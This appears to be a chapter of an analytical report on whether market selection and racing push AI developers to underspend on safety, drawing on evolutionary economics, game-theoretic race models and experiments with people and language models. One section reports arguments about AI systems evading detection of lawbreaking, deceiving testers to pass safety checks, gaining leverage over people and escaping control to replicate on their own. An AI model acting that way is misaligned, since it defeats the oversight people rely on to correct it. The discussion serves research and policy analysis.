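Selection can act on safety maintenance only if Lewontin's three conditions hold for companies. Developers must spend different shares of their budgets on maintenance, and each must keep roughly the same share for long enough that differences in growth add up. Those that spend less must also grow faster because of it, not because they started earlier or hired better engineers.

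Selection among companies doesn't require them to have offspring. When a developer triples its budget, the share of that budget it spends on upkeep counts three times as much in the industry's average, as if the developer had produced two copies of itself. But this is not a close match to the standard biological case. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that grades populations by how closely they fit Darwin's theory. In a population that fits well, parents pass on their traits accurately, small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Populations whose members grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, such as empires, are marginal cases. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, and Boudry and Friederich expect selection to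 weaken as this borrowing mixes the lines of descent.

Genes make an animal's traits persist. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave a similar role to routines, a company's habitual ways of hiring, setting prices or testing products. *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006) argues that the theory does not need a counterpart to the gene, as long as companies adjust slowly. An AI developer meets this condition if it bases each year's upkeep budget on the previous year's, but not if it resets the budget every month to suit its situation.

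### Separating selection from deliberate change

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from every other change in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

For AI developers, z is a developer's upkeep share and w is the factor by which its budget grows, with averages z̄ and w̄. The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is negative when developers with high upkeep shares grow more slowly than the others. The policy term, E(w Δz)/w̄, covers deliberate change, where Δz is the change a developer makes to its own share and E is the average across developers. Each change is multiplied by w, so changes at fast-growing developers count for more.

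Suppose three developers start with budgets of $100 million each:

| Upkeep share | Growth factor | Budget afterwards | Upkeep afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | $300 million | $15 million |
| 10% | 2.5 | $250 million | $25 million |
| 20% | 2 | $200 million | $40 million |

Upkeep falls from 11.7% of the developers' combined budget to 80/750, or 10.7%. No developer has changed its policy, so the policy term is zero. The covariance is −2.5 percentage points, and dividing it by the average growth factor of 2.5 gives the fall of one point.

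Now suppose an accident leads each developer to add two percentage points to its share during the same period. The policy term becomes +2, and the average ends at 12.7%, higher than it began. Deliberate change can therefore outweigh selection, but a single increase doesn't stop selection. If the developers kept their new shares of 7%, 12% and 22% and grew by the same factors again, the average would be back at 11.7% after that round.

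Without the accident, selection alone would lower the average to 5.9% after ten rounds, but never below 5%, the lowest share among the three developers. The average could fall below 5% only if a developer deliberately cut its share or a newcomer entered with a lower one.

The strength of selection depends on how much upkeep slows growth. With growth factors of 2.55, 2.5 and 2.45, average upkeep would fall by only 0.1 points in the first round. A negative covariance between upkeep and growth doesn't prove that upkeep slows growth. If the developer with the 20% share grew slowly because it entered the market late, the average would fall just as far, but that developer would gain nothing by cutting its upkeep.

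### Survival of the profitable

Economists have long argued that competition shapes companies whatever their managers intend. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road that was could predict where travellers would still be moving, although none of them had planned well. In a market, the companies that survive are those that actually make a profit. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, even if their profit isn't the greatest possible.

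Researchers can learn about strategic cuts to upkeep by interviewing AI executives, but they can't detect selection this way. This follows from an argument Alchian made about wages and employment. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Companies that happen to use less labour still have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average company ends up using less labour. Similarly, the AI industry's average upkeep share could fall even if every executive truthfully said that competition had never affected the safety budget.

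Companies can also survive by luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each, one player would have been ahead the whole time. A company's long success is therefore weak evidence that its policies are good, unless we know how many companies started out. Other companies may copy those policies anyway. Alchian thought uncertainty gave managers a strong reason to imitate whatever successful companies had in common, and he treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity.

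Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business prospers and can expand when its behaviour happens to match rational profit maximisation (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). Otherwise, it loses resources and survives only if somebody adds more from outside. On this argument, economists can assume that companies maximise profits even if no manager tries to. The exception for outside resources matters for AI because a developer with willing investors can lose money for years and still expand.

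In Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, companies follow rules of thumb rather than maximising anything, and those with higher earnings can reinvest more and grow faster. In such a model, maintenance spreads if it raises earnings and becomes rarer if it lowers them. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) considers the issues that motivated the book to be very much alive.

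### Why profit maximisers can die out

Dutta and Radner reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Friedman's by adding bankruptcy. Each firm in their model has uncertain earnings and a reserve of capital, and it fails when the reserve runs out. Its owner can keep earnings in the firm as protection against bad years or pay them out. Because extra capital brings diminishing returns, an owner who wants the largest total payout, discounting later money, lets the reserve grow to a fixed limit and pays out everything above it. A run of losses eventually uses up any reserve with a fixed limit, so the firm is certain to fail. If the owner always pays out less than the firm earns on average, the reserve can keep growing and the firm has a chance of surviving forever.

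For a firm that earns $1 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of $3 billion, their formulas give a most profitable reserve limit of about $12 billion if the owner discounts the future at 5% a year. Starting with a full reserve, the firm then lasts 48 years on average. At a discount rate of 10%, the most profitable limit falls to $7.4 billion and the average life to about 11 years. If the firm instead started with $12 billion and paid out a steady $500 million a year, it would have a 74% chance of never failing.

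A cash reserve resembles safety maintenance in that both cost money now to prevent a rare loss later. If the result carries over, developers that maximise profits will choose little protection, and failures will gradually drive them out of the market. Selection would then favour careful developers in the long run, contrary to the argument that competition leads developers to underinvest in maintenance.

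The long run could be centuries away, though. Dutta and Radner also let new firms enter every year. If ten profit maximisers with an expected life of 48 years start each year, along with one firm that will never fail, the number of profit maximisers levels off at about 480. The permanent firms take 480 years to match that number.

Counting firms can also be misleading. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which cautious firms eventually outnumber profit maximisers, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. If two reckless developers served most AI users, many small, careful ones would do little to protect the public. The hopeful version of the argument also requires careless developers to fail without causing a disaster that destroys their rivals too.

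### What investors and customers reward

Investors may accept less than the highest possible profit. Suppose they will put $1 billion into any company that offers payments with an expected present value of $1.2 billion, because that is what they can get elsewhere. A developer whose plans are worth $1.5 billion could then spend up to $300 million on upkeep that never earns anything and still attract them, but one whose plans are worth exactly $1.2 billion could not spend anything on such work.

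In Dutta and Radner's model, only the least productive firms that investors fund have to maximise profits. More productive firms have some freedom not to, as long as rivals can't copy the best technology instantly and without limit. Any delay in copying, however short, preserves this freedom. The developers with the most advanced technology should therefore be best able to pay for safety maintenance, but they could just as well spend the money on faster growth, higher pay or a larger headquarters. Dutta and Radner also note that the threat of a takeover may limit how much capital a cautious manager can build up.

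Shareholders may favor riskier growth than lenders do, because they can lose only their original stake while their possible gains have no fixed limit. A lender gets the same repayment whether the borrower doubles in size or grows tenfold, so it cares mainly that the borrower survives. A developer faces stronger selection against safety maintenance if it depends on shareholders who reward fast growth with more capital, since each success funds the next expansion. A developer that relies on long-term loans has more reason to avoid a ruinous incident.

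Customers can favour safety if they notice it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful models. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that pressure to release new models has also encouraged companies to build better alignment tools, and that models have been scoring better on alignment tests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less confident that markets reward safety. According to Boudry, they argue in *Evolvable AI* that online platforms may favour models that hold people's attention or get past filters, and that markets can reward an early release over a safe one.

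Both could be right, because customers reward only the safety work whose effects they notice. Concern for reputation can even discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched old transcripts and found an incident it would otherwise have missed, but a customer who compared developers by their number of published incidents would prefer a developer that had never looked.

### Breeding AI models and running wild

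Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI systems, not to the companies that make them. The systems differ, new versions resemble old ones, and people copy some more than others, so harmful traits could spread. For example, a system that has become essential to a company's daily work is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off. A system told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish when they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He expects competition to push companies to use these systems and give them more control. He also argues that competition has already eroded safety, as developers moved from programs with rules that people could inspect to networks that even their makers do not fully understand.

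Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has produced many gentle, obedient animals because breeders did not let aggressive ones reproduce. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. People still decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich consider domestication the better comparison. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

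Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition could defeat the breeders' good intentions, since a market can produce results that no single company wants. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive markets. But they attribute this to strict regulation, liability laws and customers who wanted safety, so the examples show that competition is compatible with safety under those conditions but leave open whether AI meets them. They acknowledge that AI can cause harm in many more ways than a reactor and that its workings are harder to understand. They also agree with Hendrycks that if advanced AI systems escaped human control and reproduced by themselves, or "went feral", selection among them could be very dangerous.

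Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In the exchange that Boudry describes, they object that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not affect human control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which could close the intelligence gap that keeps people in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about today's AI agents because they can only choose chess moves, while an agent may be able to run code and use the internet.

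Their other main objection is that nobody has central control over models that anyone can download, copy and modify. Boudry answers that plants and animals were also domesticated by thousands of farmers working independently, whose different aims produced a variety of breeds. People who breed models for fraud or attacks would do harm, but he attributes that harm to their aims rather than to blind selection. This distinction may not matter much to someone trying to prevent the harm.

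The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry regards misleading answers from models as imitations of human writing, and says developers retrain models that give them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that deception already emerges from training and may soon give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry answers that a model has no stake in whether its deception succeeds. But a model that misleads its testers can pass a safety test even if it has no interests of its own.

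The two sides largely agree on the remedy. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

Selection among models and selection among companies can have different effects on safety. Customers might reward obedient models, so that models become better behaved, while the developers that spend least on monitoring grow fastest. Evidence that models are becoming better behaved therefore doesn't show whether competition reduces safety maintenance.

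But the two kinds of selection are connected, because breeders can remove only the faults they find. Suppose people copy a harmful variant of a model 20% more often than other variants. It becomes rarer only if checks remove more than one in six of its copies each generation, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. With weaker checks, the variant spreads even if every developer wants to eliminate it. If competition reduces spending on monitoring and retesting, it weakens the foresight that Boudry and Friederich's argument relies on.

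### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Natural selection can act only on differences in past success, while executives can foresee an accident and pay to prevent it, even if no developer has ever failed in that way. This foresight should increase safety maintenance when the developer would bear the cost of the accident, but it also lets executives cut maintenance because they expect a rival to do so.

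There are so few leading developers, and so few rounds of failure and replacement, that luck can hide the effect of upkeep on growth. Suppose neglect adds 10 percentage points to a developer's yearly growth rate, compounded continuously, while luck varies each developer's rate each year with a standard deviation of 50 points. After five years, a careful developer still has about a 38% chance of being larger than a careless rival. Across thousands of pairs, the careless developers would clearly be larger on average, but in any single pair the careful one could easily be ahead. Having few developers makes selection less reliable without favouring either side, so the industry's upkeep depends more on the particular people who run the largest developers.

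Unlike an animal's genes, a company's budget can change overnight. Executives may raise upkeep spending after an accident, or cut it when a rival releases a new product. If such changes are frequent and large, the policy term in the Price equation matters more than the selection term, and a forecast based on selection alone will be wrong. Evolutionary theory would apply much better to a developer that kept its upkeep share constant for ten years.

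Companies can also reverse some neglect more easily than bodies can. A developer that has skipped six months of retesting can hire staff and work through the backlog, while an old animal cannot restore the heart it had when it was young. This makes it more tempting for executives to postpone upkeep until after the next release, but it also reduces the damage if they do catch up. Some losses are permanent, however. A developer cannot retrieve a model after thieves have copied it, or investigate an incident whose records it has deleted.

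Safety tools are much easier to copy than healthy organs. Suppose a new test costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. If they split the cost, each would pay $2 million and have a net gain of $2 million. Without an agreement, none of them would develop it alone, and each might wait for another to do so. Easy copying therefore spreads existing tools but can discourage investment in new ones. Even with a copied test, each developer still has to run it regularly on its own models and fix the faults it finds.

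Finally, a company has no equivalent of the separation between germ cells and body. In the expanding version of the toy model, with an outside danger of 0.01, the most successful animals have a yearly death rate of 7.25%, but their lineage can still flourish because their offspring keep multiplying after they die. A single developer with the same yearly risk would have only a 23% chance of lasting 20 years, and its failure could destroy everything it had built. Managers and staff who want their company to survive therefore have a reason to spend more on upkeep than the model implies.

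An investor with shares in many developers is more like the lineage. If one company fails, the others can make up for the loss, so the investor may tolerate neglect that would worry the company's employees. This reasoning no longer holds if a disaster at one developer could also ruin the others, because the investor's shares would then all lose value together.

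## Models and experiments on AI races

Game theorists use race models to study how executives come to neglect safety because they expect their rivals to keep going. Each developer in these models decides how much care to take based on what it expects the others to do.

### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. A team that lowers its safety level is therefore more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

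Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 1, nobody knows any team's skill, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The equilibrium safety level is then 1 divided by the number of teams, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. That chance is lower if the teams mind less about losing to one another, or if skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

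Better information can make an AI race more dangerous. In a model with two teams whose skill ranges from 0 to 2, both take full precautions when neither knows its own skill or its rival's. The chance of disaster rises to 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and to 42% if each also knows its rival's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines a race with the imitation described earlier, in which developers copy whichever approach earns more. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. In a short race, where the final prize outweighs any earnings along the way, when p is above 1 − 1/s developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But imitation leads them to safety only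 when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half.

If skipping safety precautions makes development 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers end up acting unsafely, although they would all do better if they all acted safely. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to developers, at least if harm to outsiders isn't counted. In a very long race, the prize matters less than steady earnings, and safe developers tend to do better.

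### Three developers and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, respectively. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months, and capability research becomes more productive as models improve. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace.

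The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. For a single line of development, Gan sets it at

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v] · e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model and v is the speed at which capability is rising. The term h(F) is the danger from deploying a model that capable, and k(F)·v is the danger from training stronger models whose properties are still unknown. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. When 5% of computing power goes to safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard at any given F and v to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

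Slowing down has two opposite effects. Developers have more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. With Gan's numbers, the gain in knowledge usually outweighs the extra time. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

In one model, racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A limit that binds all of them, set to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 6%. Under this limit, they would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research.

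### The contest and the hazard externality

Suppose one of the racing developers could finish a month sooner. Receiving its payoff a month earlier is worth 0.25% more to it, and better odds of winning the commercial prize add another 2.5%. It therefore keeps speeding up until saving another month would reduce everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2.75%.

If all three developers sped up by a month, they would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 8.25%, three times as much as if one sped up alone. Each would gain much less than from speeding up alone, because nobody's odds of winning the prize would change. A common rule would therefore let them speed up only until saving a month reduced the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.25%, the value of the earlier payoff.

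Gan attributes the difference to two forces, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer that falls on the others. A catastrophe would ruin all three developers equally, so each ignores two-thirds of the loss that its own speed causes the group. Gan removed each force in turn. The 37-month figure in the table follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.

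| Forces at work | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for the remaining 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the loss gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

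The contest corresponds to the premise that growth lets developers displace their rivals, and the hazard externality corresponds to the premise that outsiders bear much of the harm from neglect. In Gan's model, neither premise alone would come close to producing the full race. Their relative importance also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan set the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share of the gap fell to 44%, so the externality accounted for slightly more than the contest did.

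### Speed is not upkeep

These results describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize must depend on speed to make this an equilibrium. The contest's large share is therefore partly a result of that assumption. But the required dependence is not extreme. A developer that finished a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

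The model is less informative about safety maintenance. Every developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research whatever its rivals do, so racing raises the danger by leaving less time for that research rather than by reducing its share of computing power. Letting developers choose the share would not fix this limitation, because they earn no income from customers in the model and would therefore move computing power from customers to safety. Real developers depend on that income, which is one of the main reasons to expect them to underfund safety maintenance.

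Safety knowledge in the model also never goes out of date, unlike real protections. If it lost 5% of its value each month, the same rate of research could never raise the stock of knowledge above 1.72 or cut the hazard at a given capability and pace below 18% of its original level. Without any loss, 69 months of research would cut the hazard to about 0.3%. If protections wear out quickly, slowing down improves safety much less than Gan's figures imply, unless developers also spend more on keeping protections current.

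In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept to their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. It falls only to 66% because the lower danger makes speed more attractive, and developers move more computing power into capability research. Cheaper or better safety maintenance might similarly encourage developers to release models faster, which would offset part of the benefit.

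### When developers would rather stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask when such a preference is enough to end a race.

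Their model has two developers that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each developer's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. Advancing further risks a disaster that ends both developers' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a developer's profit by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. The developer would rather stop if its rival also stops. If the rival continues, the danger remains and the developer falls behind by stopping. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the developer would continue whatever its rival did. The race is therefore a coordination problem only when the risk is high enough that each developer would stop if the other did.

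The two developers successfully coordinate on stopping if both are rational, each knows that the other is, and each can see immediately when the other stops. The race ends no later than when the risk exceeds the extra profit from pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival. A developer that stops then knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

Competition can still lead developers to continue to a more dangerous point, even when they see the danger clearly and make no mistakes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two developers both stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time if they split the market evenly whatever they do. If a better model wins market share from the rival, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

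The result changes if developers are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A developer that stops unnoticed falls further behind every month while the danger continues. A developer that expects its rival to take long enough to notice may therefore never stop, and if neither ever stops, disaster is certain. Faster detection ensures that the race ends, but each developer would still rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, so they take the technology somewhat further than they would if both could see everything immediately.

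Whether developers race also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which two rational developers would both want to stop immediately, but each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. If each thinks this too likely, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, they are very unlikely to race forever.

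At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both developers stop immediately, because a developer that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. Even faster monitoring restores that equilibrium.

### Pausing, pacing and hidden models

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can slow down or speed up at any time, as real developers can. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant rate that is slower than capability at full speed. The developers are in danger whenever the more advanced one's capability is ahead of safety, so a pause does not end the danger until safety catches up. This is closer to the situation that makes safety maintenance necessary, because existing models can still cause harm after development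 stops.

An example with invented numbers shows what sustains a race in this model. Full-speed development raises a developer's own profit by 60% a year and lowers its rival's by 50%, so both profits grow by 10% a year when both race. Safety advances half as fast as capability at full speed. If both developers keep pace with safety instead of racing, their profits grow by 5% a year and they run no risk. Suppose that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety:

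- Below 5% a year, joint pacing cannot last. Racing together adds five points to each developer's growth, which is worth more than avoiding the danger.
- Between 5% and 30% a year, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- Above 30% a year, permanent racing breaks down. Even against a rival that always races, a developer in the lead would gain by keeping to safety's pace for a while, although this would cut the growth of its profit by 30 points.

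In the middle range, both developers would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. They may therefore keep racing only because each expects the other to. In the lowest range, by contrast, better communication would not help, because both developers prefer to race. The model includes only the developers' own losses, so a hazard too low to deter them from racing could still be far too high for the public.

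Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at four-fifths of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 30% to 2% and 12%. At one-fifth of full speed, they would rise to 8% and 48%. Developers in the model cannot affect this rate, but real developers help determine it through their monitoring, testing and repairs. Neglecting this work could therefore also make it harder for them to agree to slow down.

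Patience also makes pacing more attractive, at least when the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because a patient developer gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. Similarly, in the toy model of repair, investors' impatience lowered the best level of upkeep.

Developers can also hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A developer that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the invented example, joint pacing can last only if the delay is less than about 22 months when the hazard is 10% a year. The limit is under five months at 6% and six years at 20%. If the danger is high enough, pacing can last whatever the delay. But under the looser definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for hidden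 models, joint racing is also possible at every delay.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, but the models differ in what developers can do with the information. In the older model, developers choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a rival's response discourages them from speeding up. Information about a rival's safety work might therefore do more good if developers can still change their plans.

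### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the budget problem behind safety maintenance. In its model, companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

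If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect AGI to hurt them on average. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose five equal companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each loses 40. A company that races has a 12% chance of winning without a catastrophe, so its expected result is 12 − 16, or −4. If it leaves the race and the risk stays the same, its expected result is −16. If its departure lowered the risk to 35%, its expected result would still be −14. All five would do better if none of them raced, because each would then get zero.

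In this model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources lower the risk when there are few competitors, because companies put enough of the money into safety, but raise it when there are many. A larger budget can therefore help safety maintenance in one market and not in another, even if every company divides its money rationally.

Gan also finds that the number of developers affects the risk. If the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on how many developers there are, two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. Three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%, which raises the probability to 81%. If each additional developer instead adds its own danger, developers may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still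 rises in all of Gan's calculations.

The models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a company convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors slow down. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is large compared with what developers keep if they don't win it. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

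Competition can also delay AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy a risky system too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself. Fewer companies may then enter the market than would be best even for the companies themselves. A developer that waits to see which safeguards fail elsewhere could avoid some mistakes, but only if another developer deploys first.

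### How people play a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people recruited online play a race for money, with each person acting as a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

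Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 1 point for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the player earned 0.6 for Safe and 2 for Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

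The danger came at the end. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who finished behind faced no such risk. The rules imply these expected scores for players who never change their choice:

| Player's choice in every round | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
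|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At the lowest risk, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At the higher risks, matching the rival is better, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. But players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%.

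Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers added the 10% condition later because their model predicted a clearer difference there.

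The clearest pattern in further analysis was that people tended to follow a rival's Unsafe choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence that people took more risks when behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves did not become clearly more cautious when ahead.

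The scoring, rather than fear of falling behind, could explain part of this behaviour. A player who expects to lose gains 1.4 points from every Unsafe move and will never face a setback. A developer that expects to fail also has less reason to prevent later harm but, unlike a losing player, its models can still injure people and its managers may face lawsuits.

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the results with a model in which strategies spread by imitation. The model matched people's behaviour best when higher scores gave a strategy only a small advantage and players often experimented at random. With stronger selection, according to a later paper on the same game, the model predicts 98% Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People's behaviour did not change this sharply, which is a reason for caution about race models that assume precise calculation.

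Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. It also didn't involve maintenance. A test of underinvestment in maintenance would need protections that wear out unless players pay to renew them, and a comparison group that plays without a rival. It should also vary whether the damage from neglect occurs before or after somebody wins the prize.

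### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54%. The rate was lower for GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%), and higher for three Gemini models (73% to 83%).

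People and models with similar averages still played differently. Individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models stayed within a much narrower range. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk.

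It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, it played Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, although the rules had not changed.

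Games with three to five players did not generally support the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers described its company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Adding players did not consistently make the language models more reckless, contrary to what most of the race models would predict.

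## Competition and safety spending in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

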